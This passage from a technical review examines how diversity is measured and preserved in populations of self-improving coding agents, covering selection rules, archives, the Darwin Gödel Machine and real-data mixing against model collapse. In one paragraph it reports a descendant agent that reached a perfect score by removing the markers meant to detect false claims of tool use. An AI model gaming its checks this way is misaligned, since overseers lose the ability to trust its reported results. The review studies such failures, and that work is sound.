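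*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to the other Hill orders. The order-2 version can be computed without eigenvalues, because it equals one over the average squared similarity. For the four distinct agents, that is 1/0.375, or 2.67.

The similarities often come from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in the number of topics, in how evenly the sentences were spread among topics, or in how different the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Graph Entropy did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance is the most common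 measure in this field, but Su and colleagues advise against it because several alternatives did better.

No measure responded to only one of the three differences, so an operator cannot tell from a rise in any of these scores what has changed. Mean pairwise distance detected both the number of topics and their evenness poorly with one embedding model but reasonably well with another. Embeddings designed to capture writing style could not detect differences in topic. Su's team tested sentences, so the ranking of measures may not hold for programs. An operator can test a measure on agents by making a few sets with known differences and checking whether the measure puts them in the right order.

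### Correlated errors and population coverage

The correlation between two models' errors can serve as a measure of how similarly they behave on tasks. Kohli's effective number of voters is one divided by the average correlation across all pairs, including each model's correlation of 1 with itself. It was 2.18 for nine models. If every pair of different models in that group had exactly the average correlation for such pairs, 0.391, the group's Vendi score would be 6.1.

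Both figures are effective numbers, but they suit different uses. Kohli's measures how much averaging votes can reduce error, and shared mistakes severely limit that reduction. The Vendi score gives more weight to variation beyond what members share, so it suits a system that can keep a correct answer even when only one member gives it.

A more direct measure for such a system is *population coverage*, the share of tasks that at least one member solves. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the score of the best agent. In one run of Group-Evolving Agents, a system in which parents share their records, the population solved 9 more of the 60 tasks than its best agent did, a gap of 15 percentage points. Over several runs, the gap averaged 14.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and 14.4 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming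 languages. Yan and colleagues conclude that useful abilities are scattered across the population. Their method, which improves each parent using records from all the agents, reduced the gap to 10.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 0.6 on Polyglot.

Part of a coverage gap is luck, because a population of 20 agents has had 20 attempts at each task. Suppose all 20 are identical copies of an agent that always solves 40 of the tasks and has a 10% chance of solving each of the other 20. The luckiest copy will solve about 45 tasks, and the copies together will solve about 58. The gap is around 13 tasks, although the population has no diversity.

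Repeated tests by Yan and colleagues show that this happens in practice. On Polyglot, the populations evolved by Group-Evolving Agents solved all 60 tasks between them. But when Yan and colleagues ran the best agent from one of these populations five more times, it solved 53 to 57 tasks per run and every task at least once across the five runs, which matched the coverage of the whole population.

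The best agent's score is also partly luck, which makes the gap look smaller than it would against a typical run. On SWE-bench, the best agent from the main run of Group-Evolving Agents solved 43 tasks during the search but averaged just under 40 in five later tests.

For a fair comparison, the operator can run the best agent as many times as the population has members and count the tasks it covers. Only the population's coverage beyond this is evidence that its members have different abilities. Yan and colleagues did not report this comparison for populations of 20, so it is unclear how much of their gap would remain.

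### Measures of ancestry

A family tree gives measures of diversity that do not depend on tasks or labels. One is the number of generations back to the *most recent common ancestor*, the latest agent from which every current member descends. If agents reproduce at random in a population of constant size *n*, two randomly chosen agents last shared an ancestor *n* generations ago on average, and the whole population last shared one about 2*n* generations ago. If 100 agents share an ancestor only 10 generations back, the population has very probably been through a bottleneck or strong selection.

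If a system began with one founder and never deletes anything from its archive, that founder is still a member and is always the common ancestor, however few lineages still produce new agents. The operator should therefore calculate the time back to the common ancestor for recent agents only.

Hernandez, Lalejini and Dolson (2021), in *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?*, tested whether ancestry predicts success. Their main measure was *mean pairwise distance*, the number of parent-child links on the path between two surviving types, averaged over all pairs. In one example, a population has five types that all come from the same parent, so every pair is two links apart. Another population has only two types, but its ancestry is more varied because they are six links apart. The results were similar for *evolutionary distinctiveness*, which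 divides the age of each branch leading to a type by the number of surviving types on that branch, then adds up these values.

Hernandez and colleagues combined five selection rules with five problems, and studied most closely a problem designed to reward exploring many paths at once. Populations of 500 evolved for 500,000 generations, with 50 runs for each rule. The number of different behaviours in a population was not consistently correlated with its ancestral distance, and the correlation was sometimes negative. The researchers then measured how much each kind of diversity helped to predict later fitness, beyond what earlier fitness predicted. Under the three selection rules designed to maintain diversity, ancestral diversity was the better predictor, even tens of thousands of generations ahead.

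Both kinds of diversity predicted fitness much less well on the other four problems, though ancestral diversity was the better predictor wherever the two clearly differed. Even on the main problem, among runs with the same selection rule, those that ended with more ancestral diversity did not consistently end with higher fitness. The pilot data showed a strong correlation for one rule, but it disappeared when Hernandez's team repeated the experiment. The results support logging ancestry, which adds little overhead, but they are too inconsistent to justify stopping a run because its ancestral diversity is low.

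Results from coding agents also suggest caution in judging a search by how concentrated its ancestry is. In one run of Yan's method, an agent from generation 1 was a parent of 30 of the 36 later children, and the run produced agents that solved all 60 Polyglot tasks. In a run of Group-Evolving Agents, an agent from generation 1 was a parent of 14 of the 16 later children, and the best descendant solved 54 tasks. Reproduction was about equally concentrated in the two runs, so concentration cannot explain the difference in results. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each system diagnosed the parent's faults. However, both runs were short and the agents could solve nearly all the tasks, and a narrow ancestry might do more harm in a longer search.

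### Missed types, spurious types and labels

Small samples miss rare types, just as small founding populations do, and this affects the count of types most. *H* is more reliable when the operator calculates it from pairs of distinct agents. Ten agents drawn from a population with 20 equally common types form 45 pairs. On average, 2.25 of those pairs match, or 1/20, which is the true matching probability. A single sample can still be far off, because it could easily contain no matching pairs, or five. Ran's figures for kernels have a similar limit, because a set of ten can never show more than ten routes.

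Models that smooth their output cause the opposite error by adding spurious types to the count. For one of Gilestro's sequence-generating networks, the count did not rise steadily as he added more real data. He therefore used the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Σ*pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the true share of type *i* and *qᵢ* is the model's share. It is zero for a perfect match and grows when the model gives little probability to a type that is common in reality. If two skills should be equally common and a model has them in the ratio 98 to 2, the count is still 2, but the divergence is 1.27. Calculating it requires a known reference, such as the original data or a large sample of the founders' output.

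The result depends partly on who defines the categories. To identify PiEvo's dominant strategy, Ran and colleagues had to decide which differently worded instructions meant the same thing, and they did not have a second person label the data independently. An operator can measure this effect by having two people sort the same 50 agents separately and calculating the index from each set of labels. A change in the index over time means little if it is smaller than the difference between the two results.

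### Whether more diversity means better results

Two versions of FML-bench, a benchmark for AI research agents, report different results on whether diversity helps. *FML-bench* (2025) reports that AIDE and TheAIScientist explored more diversely than Claude Code (scoring 23.5 and 24.7, against 8.8) and also performed better overall. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks and found no significant association between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final performance. Agents that converged early and explored in a focused direction tended to do better. By contrast, a 2025 study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues, cited in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), found that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicted its score on MLE-bench, another machine-learning benchmark.

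The studies may disagree partly because their tasks differ. The 2026 version of FML-bench suggests that a simple greedy search does well when improvements are easy to find, and that broader search helps when they are rare. The studies also compare whole agents that differ in many ways besides diversity, and six agents are too few to rule out a moderate effect. None of the studies shows that raising a diversity index would improve a given system.

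An operator can test more directly whether existing variety is useful by removing one lineage at a time from the results and counting the tasks that only that lineage solves. Every lineage should get the same number of repeated attempts at those tasks. A lineage that solves such tasks is worth keeping even if it barely changes the index. One that solves none may still lead to something useful later, but its contribution to the index is not evidence that it will.

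## Choosing a population size and selection rules that keep lineages alive

A lineage that can solve tasks no other lineage can helps later generations only if the selection rule keeps choosing its members as parents. Selection usually eliminates lineages much faster than drift does, and a larger population delays their loss only slightly. The number of founders worth starting with therefore depends on how the system picks parents and how many changes the budget allows per founder.

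### Takeover time

In *tournament selection*, a common rule in evolutionary computation, the system fills each place in the next generation by drawing *s* agents at random and copying the one with the highest score. Suppose one agent out of *N* has the best score and copying creates no new variants. A place goes to another agent only if all *s* draws miss the best agent and its copies. If the other agents make up a share *q* of the population, their expected share after one round is *q*ˢ, and it keeps shrinking the same way each round.

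At the start, *q* is 1 − 1/*N*. The takeover is practically complete when *q* has fallen to 1/*N*, which leaves one other agent. The number of generations this takes is about

(ln *N* + ln ln *N*)/ln *s*

Goldberg and Deb published this approximation in 1991. For *N* = 64, ln *N* + ln ln *N* is 5.58. Dividing by ln 2 gives about eight generations for tournaments of two, and dividing by ln 4 gives about four for tournaments of four. Under drift alone, the same population would take 44 generations to lose even half of its expected *H*.

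| Population | *s* = 2 | *s* = 4 | *s* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 800 | 12.4 | 6.2 | 4.1 |

Increasing the population a hundredfold, from 8 agents to 800, only triples the takeover time. Takeover is even faster under other common selection rules. If the operator keeps the top quarter of 64 agents and copies each survivor four times, the best agent's copies fill the population in three rounds.

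Takeovers are easy to miss at first. With 64 agents and tournaments of two, the leader's copies make up about 12% of the population after three generations, 40% after five and 87% after seven. The leader can also disappear by bad luck, since the 128 draws in the first round have a 13% chance of missing it. Many systems prevent this by always copying the top agent.

In a real self-improvement loop, new variants keep appearing, and a child from another lineage may overtake the leader and begin to take over the population, but only if that lineage is still producing children. The selection rule favors whichever agent has the highest score at the time, and when tests are noisy, that agent may just be the luckiest one.

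### Many founders or long development

With a fixed budget, each extra founder leaves fewer changes for the others. Suppose an operator can create 80 new agents and divides them equally among the founders. Each founder independently has a one-in-five chance of being promising, and nobody can tell in advance which ones are. The best number of founders then depends on how many steps separate a promising founder from the design the operator wants.

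The table compares two cases. In the first, a promising founder needs a single rare change, and each attempt has a 5% chance of producing it. In the second, the founder needs three improvements in sequence, and each attempt has a 20% chance of producing the next one.

| Founders | Attempts for each | Chance of success, one rare change | Chance of success, three improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20% | 20% |
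| 2 | 40 | 32% | 36% |
| 4 | 20 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 10 | 49% | 41% |
| 16 | 5 | 52% | 17% |
| 80 | 1 | 55% | 0% |

If the design takes only one change, spreading the budget over more founders always helps, though each added founder helps less. If it takes three changes, four or five founders work best, and sixteen do worse than one. Adding founders would help less if they were correlated, as was true for the chance that at least one founder has a skill.

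Long chains of improvements are probably more realistic for agents that rewrite their own code, because later edits often depend on earlier ones. An operator who doesn't know how many steps the chain will have can start with a moderate number of founders and stop developing some of them later, but risks abandoning a promising lineage too early. If each attempt to improve such a lineage has a 20% chance of success, five attempts will all fail 33% of the time, and ten will all fail 11% of the time.

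### When theory favours a large population

Researchers have proved that a larger population can help or harm a simple evolutionary algorithm, depending on the problem. He and Yao showed in 2002 that, for some kinds of problem, using a population instead of a single candidate cuts the expected running time from exponential to polynomial in the size of the problem. In 2012, Tianshi Chen and colleagues proved that a large population can be harmful on one problem with several peaks.

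A larger founding population can make a search more likely to get stuck if all the founders compete for the same places. Suppose each founder has a 10% chance of quickly finding a design that scores well but cannot be improved further. The chance that at least one founder finds it is 19% with two founders and 88% with twenty. A single lineage with that design is enough to displace the slower lineages before they have developed.

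The selection rule can matter more than the number of agents. Dirk Sudholt's survey of proofs about population diversity covers a problem called TwoMax, in which a string of zeros and ones scores the number of zeros or the number of ones, whichever is larger. The aim is to find both of the best strings, all zeros and all ones. When new strings replace the lowest scorers, a population that is small relative to the string length almost always ends up with only mostly-zero strings or only mostly-one strings, because the group that gets ahead displaces the other.

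*Deterministic crowding* avoids this by letting a child compete only with its own parent. The child replaces the parent if it is at least as good, and otherwise the system discards it. Each of the *N* starting strings therefore keeps one descendant and climbs towards a peak independently. The method finds both peaks unless all the strings start on the same side, so its probability of success is about 1 − 2¹⁻ᴺ, or 99.2% for eight strings.

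An operator with eight founding agents could use the same rule by giving each founder's lineage one permanent place. The system would then keep using attempts on lineages that will never produce useful agents. The rule also wouldn't have kept the low-scoring intermediate versions that some improvements need, because a child that scores below its parent never replaces it.

### How many variants to make per generation

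Operators also have to choose how many children each parent has before the system picks one to continue from. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, derived an optimal number for a simple model. A lineage starts some distance from the best behaviour and produces *n* variants in each generation. Each variant closes a random share of the remaining gap, between zero and a maximum ρ, and an evaluator picks the one closest to the best behaviour. Learning then closes a further share λ of what is left.

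In the simulations, ρ was 0.5 and λ was 0.1. Cutting the loss from imperfect behaviour to 1% of its initial value took 22 generations with learning alone, 6.2 with one variant per generation, 4.9 with two, 4.1 with five and 3.9 with ten. Most of the gain comes from the first variant. Going from five to ten saves only 0.2 generations because no variant can close more than half of the gap.

To find the best number, Lo and Zhao divide the cost of a generation by the speed of improvement. If learning costs one unit and each variant costs *c*, the quantity to minimise is

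(1 + *cn*)/(κ + 2*Gₙ*)

where κ = −2 ln(1 − λ) is the speed from learning alone and *Gₙ* is the average gain from the best of *n* variants, measured on a logarithmic scale. With the same ρ and λ, the formula gives one variant per generation when a variant costs as much as the learning step, three when it costs a tenth as much and eleven when it costs a hundredth.

In the model, the best number of variants also provably rises as the problem gets easier, where "easier" means that one variant can close more of the gap. On a hard problem, extra variants can make only small improvements, so the same money produces more progress when spent on another generation.

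This result can guide the number of children per parent, but not the number of founders. Every variant in the model moves in the right direction, so there are no local optima to get stuck in and no separate lineages to protect. A coding agent's edits often make it worse, so it would need more variants to get a good one.

The model also assumes an evaluator that can recognise the best variant. When Lo and Zhao replaced the true target with a wrong one, extra variants made the lineage reach the wrong behaviour sooner. Zhang and colleagues saw a real case of faulty evaluation when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine, their self-rewriting coding agent, to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. After only two changes in its line, one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect these false reports.

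### Archives, islands, novelty search and MAP-Elites

Evolutionary computation has several methods for stopping the current leader from displacing the rest of the population, and they protect different things. An archive protects individual agents by keeping them available as parents, so a bad edit can't destroy a good ancestor. But if the selection rule always picks the top scorer as the parent, the other 99 agents in an archive of 100 produce no further descendants.

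To protect separate lines of development, the system can divide the population into groups called *islands*, breed each one separately and occasionally copy agents between them. A single lineage takes over a small island faster than it would take over the whole population. With tournaments of two, for example, 64 agents split into eight islands of eight become uniform within each island in about four generations, instead of about eight for the undivided population. However, up to eight lineages then survive for as long as the islands stay apart, whereas the undivided population would have only one.

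Copying between islands can undo this. FunSearch, a program-evolving system from Google DeepMind, regularly clears the worse half of its islands and restarts each with a founding population of one, a program copied from a surviving island. This avoids wasting the budget on poor islands, but with ten islands, it leaves at most five independent lines. Islands also can't stop a proposer from making the same edit on all of them, just as Lenski's twelve separate bacterial populations mostly found similar improvements.

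*Novelty search*, which Lehman and Stanley developed, protects unusual behaviour. The system records what each candidate does, such as where a robot ends up in a maze, and measures the average distance from that behaviour to the most similar ones found so far. It picks the candidates with the largest distances as parents, regardless of their scores on the task. In a maze where heading straight for the goal leads into dead ends, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs, whereas selection by distance to the goal succeeded in 3.

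Novelty search works in a maze because there are a limited number of places to reach. An AI agent can differ from earlier agents in countless useless ways, such as writing ever stranger log messages, so someone has to choose a description of behaviour in which differences are likely to be useful. Novelty search by itself also gives no reason to keep refining a good design.

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, keeps the best candidate of each kind. The operator chooses a few features and divides their values into a grid. The system picks an occupied cell at random, changes a copy of the candidate there and tests this child to find which cell it belongs in. The child enters if the cell is empty or the child scores higher than the candidate already there. AlphaEvolve's program database combines ideas from MAP-Elites and island models.

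In the example with six agents on base model A and two on B, the grid could cross two base models with five memory designs, making ten cells. No agent on A could then displace one on B, however well it scored. But the grid protects only the differences that the operator included. Two agents with different planning methods but the same base model and memory design would still compete for one cell. The agents in the five cells for base model A could also all descend from one founder, so a full grid may contain few lineages.

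### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-known test of an archive in a self-improving AI system. Its single founder was a coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them in full. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. In the SWE-bench experiment, every agent used the same frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

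In each iteration, the system picked a parent from the archive, and a separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's records from failed tasks and proposed one improvement. The parent then edited its own code to make that improvement, producing a child. The system tested the child on ten tasks and, if it could still edit code, on 50 more. It tested the strongest agents on another 140. Any child that ran and could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

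The system picked parents at random with a weight of

1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *m*)

where *a* is the agent's score as a fraction and *m* is its number of working children. An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With ten children, its weight falls to 0.045, slightly below the 0.047 of a childless agent that scores only 20%. The rule favours good agents but keeps shifting attempts to neglected ones.

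The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run, the best score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tested three restricted versions. The table gives their scores on the task subsets used during the search. The founder scored 20% on the SWE-bench subset and 14% on the Polyglot subset.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
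|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent in the archive | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The founder makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, the full system gained 27 points over the version without an archive. The version that always returned to the best agent gained nearly 17 of those points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from being able to go back after a bad edit, which Xu's self-editing agent could not do. The other 10 points are the evidence that spreading attempts across the archive also helps.

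Two agents in the winning agent's lineage, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. Later changes to each eventually produced an agent better than all its predecessors. A rule that accepted only improvements would have ended this lineage at iteration 4. That rule might have found an equally good lineage elsewhere, and some of the drop in scores could be noise, so a single run cannot show that keeping the weaker agents was necessary.

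Some of the full system's advantage could also come from spending more. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, against about $10,000 each for the version without an archive and the version in which the founder made every edit. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, with an average score of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they reported no such repeats for the restricted versions.

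The earlier experiment's scores are now out of date. In 2026, Yan and colleagues used the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with a newer model, and their starting agent solved 52% of them before any evolution. The earlier experiment's comparison of selection rules is still useful. It also shows that a loop can improve a great deal from one founding harness, but it doesn't show whether more founders would have helped, because no run started with several.

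### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging a parent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, or HGM, mentioned earlier (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*), rates an agent by its *clade*, meaning the agent together with all its descendants. It estimates the agent's promise as the share of tests that the whole clade passes.

Suppose agent X passed 6 of 10 tests and its children passed 12 of 30, while agent Y passed 4 of 10 and its children passed 18 of 30. A rule based on individual scores would select X. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to select Y, because Y's clade (Y and its children) passed 22 of 40 tests (55%), while X's passed 18 of 40 (45%).

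The system picks parents by *Thompson sampling*. For each clade, it draws a random success rate from the range that fits the test results so far, and the clade with the highest draw supplies the next parent. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it still has a reasonable chance of being picked. A new agent that has failed its only test still has a 25% chance of drawing a success rate above one half. The system reduces the randomness as the budget runs out.

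The machine creates another agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to a power α between 0 and 1, is at least the number of agents. Otherwise, it tests the agents it has. If α is 0.5, it can add an agent after 100 tests if it has ten or fewer, and after 400 tests if it has twenty or fewer. The population grows as tests accumulate, so the operator doesn't have to fix its size in advance.

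Wang and colleagues tested how well the measure each system uses to choose parents correlated with the later success of those parents' descendants. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44 for two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent. For the clade estimate, they were 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot.

The improvement in final results was smaller. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 (56.7%), while the earlier systems solved 32 (53.3%) and 30 (50%). The saving in computing time is more convincing than this two-task lead, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half as much.

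The estimate can mislead an operator looking for rare successes. It averages over all of a clade's tests, although in theory only the best descendant the clade will produce matters. A lineage with one excellent agent and many failures can therefore look worse than a uniformly mediocre one. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by testing high scorers more often, which gives those agents more weight in the average.

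### Sharing evidence across a population

The systems described so far use the population mainly as a supply of parents. Group-Evolving Agents (Weng et al., 2026) also lets parents learn from each other. It picks a small group of parents and shows each one the group's task records and past changes before it proposes edits, so one lineage can adopt a discovery made in another.

According to figures from Weng's team that Yan and colleagues reproduce, Group-Evolving Agents scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 56.7% using the same models. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. Each system created 60 agents for SWE-bench and 40 for Polyglot, so the higher scores did not come from a larger population.

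Sharing may also make lineages more alike. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies groups of agents that develop research proposals together. It reports that dense communication speeds up premature convergence and that adding agents brings diminishing returns. Those agents discussed ideas rather than evolving code, but the risk is similar if every parent sees and copies the same successful edit.

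Yan and colleagues' Population-Centered Evolution goes further by using records from every tested agent, including those that will never be parents. Before editing a parent, the system picks a task and compares how all the agents handled it. It counts the successes and failures, looks for a pattern that might explain them, and suggests which files to inspect. It then checks the parent's own code and records to see whether the explanation applies to that parent.

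In one case, the system had records of 17 agents attempting the same software issue. Six had solved it, ten had submitted nothing and one had submitted only a test. The records showed that allowing more retries had not reliably prevented empty submissions. After inspecting the parent, the system added a check for an empty submission and a limited number of repair attempts. With only one parent's records, it would have been harder to tell whether the failure was a fluke or which fixes had already failed.

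Yan and colleagues compared the two methods using the same models, starting harness and parent-selection rule, with 20 children per run. They ran each method twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot.

| Measure | Group-Evolving Agents | Population-Centered Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, best score during search | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| SWE-bench, final score on 200 tasks | 68.9% | 72.1% |
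| Polyglot, best score during search | 85.6% | 99.4% |
| Polyglot, final score on 225 tasks | 90.8% | 96.7% |

The search scores are averages over all runs, and the final scores come from each method's main run. Every run of Population-Centered Evolution beat every run of the other method during the search, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. Population-Centered Evolution also used 36% fewer tokens on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot, mainly because its agents finished tasks in fewer steps.

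Further tests on Polyglot suggest that the benefit comes from comparing agents. Versions of the system that received some form of population-wide evidence had solved between 98.3% and 100% of the 60 search tasks by the end. A version that received a separate summary of each agent, without comparing them, reached 93.3%. Each version was run only once and the scores were close to the maximum, so the exact gap is uncertain.

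The largest single improvements in the three Polyglot runs were 17, 19 and 18 tasks, compared with 6, 6 and 8 for Group-Evolving Agents. In each case, the parent had scored below the population's median. Yan and colleagues conclude that their method does not depend on a diverse population or on an agent with a rare skill. This complicates the case for keeping many lineages breeding, since a retired lineage can still provide evidence about which changes work. But that evidence can't replace an active lineage that has something the others can't copy, such as a different base model.

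No published comparison tests all four systems under the same conditions, and their scores can't be combined into one ranking because the models and budgets differ. The matched results support keeping every test record and using these records to diagnose failures. They provide less evidence about which parent-selection rule to use, because Yan and colleagues used the same one for both methods.

### Searches that settle too early

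A search can appear to be working well while it repeats one good solution. In *APEX*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 attempts at a maze of 25 rooms, with ten steps per attempt. One agent used Reflexion, a method in which a model writes advice to itself after each attempt. This agent found a route to a reward of 40 and kept repeating that route, but never found the room worth 80. An agent with no memory occasionally reached that room by chance.

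The Reflexion agent had a higher average score but a lower maximum, as it did in most of the three text adventure games that Li and colleagues used for this comparison. An operator who monitored only the average would have preferred the agent that had stopped exploring. Later generations of a self-improving system can build on the best result, so operators also need to track the maximum score and the variety of attempts.

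Li and colleagues' own system, APEX, consistently reached the room worth 80. It keeps a map of goals that records which must come before others, how often the agent has tried each one, and what reward followed. Every few attempts, a language model reads the recent records and adds options that the agent saw but did not pursue. The system tries any untested goal first, then uses Thompson sampling to choose among the rest.

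Both parts raised scores on the game Ztuu. The full system averaged 29 points over its last five attempts, compared with 5 without the step that adds unexplored options. When it kept that step but picked the goal with the best average reward, apart from occasional random choices, it averaged 1. In the game Pentari, adding the untried goal of opening a chest raised the average score from 28 to 43. But APEX can only list options suggested by what the agent has already seen, so it misses strategies outside that experience.

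Good ideas can also disappear because their first version is poor. Ran and colleagues found that the language models in their searches dropped approaches after a weak first attempt. This is a serious problem when a new idea has to compete with one the system has already refined. Suppose a new kernel design reaches 40% of the target speed on its first attempt, while the current design has reached 70% after thirty revisions. If the current design also started at 40%, there is no reason to think the new one is worse.

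One remedy is to let new lineages compete only with others at a similar stage. Gregory Hornby's 2006 *age-layered population structure* divides the population into layers by how long each lineage has been evolving. New random candidates regularly enter the youngest layer, where older ones can't displace them. The operator of an AI system can get much of the same protection by guaranteeing each new design principle a fixed number of revisions before comparing it with the leader.

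Gilestro's simulation of 60 agents also converged early when selection did nothing to preserve diversity. By the takeover formula, one lineage would fill a population of that size in only about eight generations under tournaments of two. The simulation can't show how much a rule that preserves diversity would help with real coding agents, whose edits may all come from the same model.

Some direct evidence also comes from AI research agents. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) follows up the correlation described earlier between idea diversity and MLE-bench scores with a controlled experiment. The researchers changed how varied an agent's ideas were and found that greater variety improved performance, which is stronger evidence than the correlation alone. However, the experiment concerns the ideas that one agent tries on a task,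 and the benefit of keeping several lineages alive over many generations could be larger or smaller.

### Dividing a small budget

A budget of 80 new agents is too small to protect eight founding lineages properly and also develop the best of them. Giving each lineage ten attempts would use all 80. Giving each five would leave 40 for development, but in the earlier example, a third of the promising lineages would show no improvement after five attempts. With four founders, the operator can give each one ten attempts and still have 40 left for development.

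The four should differ in components that the loop can't recreate. In the running example, it makes sense to keep two agents on base model A and both agents on B, preferably with harnesses of different origins. Harness features that only the other four agents had can go into the archive as code for the proposer to read and perhaps reintroduce.

During the first 40 attempts, members of each lineage should compete only with one another, and the archive should keep children that score below their parents. The remaining attempts can go to parents chosen by the results of their clades, with a small share reserved for each base model. If B gets one attempt in eight, it receives five of the last 40. This keeps its lineage producing children and takes little from the rest of the search, but five attempts are too few to expect a long series of improvements.

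With a larger budget of 800 new agents, eight founders could have 20 protected attempts each, which would use only a fifth of the total. Beyond that, the operator has to weigh adding another founder against developing the existing ones further. Another founder is worth more if it solves tasks that all the others fail, but less if its lineage would get too few attempts to build on that difference.

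## Bringing in variation from outside the founding population

A selection rule can preserve lineages, but it cannot add a component that none of them has. If eight agents run on base models A and B and the loop edits only their harnesses, the operator has to add any third base model. The operator can also bring in real training data, models trained elsewhere, hints from experts, or new tasks and tests. New models and designs need the same early protection from selection as the founding lineages.

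### Real data: count and share

When each model learns from its predecessor's output, the operator can mix real examples into every generation's training data. Gilestro compares these examples to immigrants joining an isolated population. Each model trains on *n* samples of its predecessor's output and *m* samples of real data. The real data has heterozygosity *H*ᵣ.

When *m* is much smaller than *n*, drift removes a share 1/*n* of *H* per generation. Real data push *H* back up. Two draws from the training pool include a real sample with probability about 2*m*/*n*, and such a pair differs with average probability *H*ᵣ. The two effects balance when

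*H*/*n* = (2*m*/*n*)(*H*ᵣ − *H*), which gives *H* = *H*ᵣ × 2*m*/(2*m* + 1)

When the number of inherited samples (*n*) is much larger than the number of real samples added each generation (*m*), the share of the real data's *H* that is kept depends almost entirely on *m*. One real sample per generation keeps about 2/3, or 67%, and ten keep about 20/21, or 95%. Gilestro's exact formula for the remaining *H* is *H*ᵣ × *m*(2*n* + *m* − 1)/(*n* + 2*nm* + *m*²), where *H*ᵣ is the real data's *H*, and his simulations agree with it to within 0.5%. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb of one migrant per generation.

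The count of real samples determines where *H* settles, but their share determines how soon it gets there. The same model gives these values for ten real samples per generation:

| Inherited samples | Real share | *H* kept in the long run | Generations to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.8% | 95.1% | 7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 95.2% | 330 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 95.2% | 33,000 |

If the population starts out diverse, slow change does no harm, because a large sample also drifts slowly. But if the founder had little variety, ten real samples among a million will not restore the missing variety within any realistic run.

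Ten random samples will also almost always miss a rare skill. If one real example in 10,000 shows the skill, ten samples have only a 0.1% chance of including it. As with the rare edits discussed earlier, raising that chance to 63% takes about 10,000 samples in every generation. Even then, a single copy can disappear in the next round of sampling.

Choosing examples of a skill takes much less data than drawing at random and hoping to include it. Gilestro divided 1,000 simulated items into ten topics. When all the real data came from one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when the same amount of data was spread over all ten. Gilestro also cites a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, in which about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on twenty times more data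 than the smallest.

Trained networks may need more real data than the formula implies. Gilestro's image generator, which exaggerates its most common outputs, needed about 10% real digits to keep all thirty kinds. That is roughly twice the share that preserved 95% of *H* in his simulation. Someone also has to check that the examples are correct, which is expensive when it requires experts or experiments.

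### Why other studies recommend more real data

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, reached an equivalent formula but measured the squared error in the frequencies a model learns. If a share α of *n* training samples is real in every generation, the expected error settles at

*R*₀/(1 − (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − α)²)

where *R*₀ is the error of a model trained on *n* real samples. With ten real samples in 10,000, the error is 476 times *R*₀, and with half the samples real it is 1.33 times *R*₀. Yet the model with ten real samples still keeps 95% of *H*, because *R*₀ is only a ten-thousandth of *H*ᵣ. Ten samples may be enough to keep common skills in circulation, but accurate frequencies require far more.

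A focus on prediction error also favours large shares. Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, analysed linear regression with more parameters than data points. Each round combines fresh real labels, with weight *w*, and labels from the previous model, with weight 1 − *w*. For models that fit their training data exactly, the part of the error that comes from noise is proportional to

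(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²)/(*w*(2 − *w*))

This equals 1 with only real labels and 4.3 at *w* = 0.1. Its minimum is 0.62, at *w* ≈ 0.618. Some synthetic data help here because the previous model's labels contain information from earlier real labels. For ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, the best weight on real data was at least one half in every case Garg and colleagues solved.

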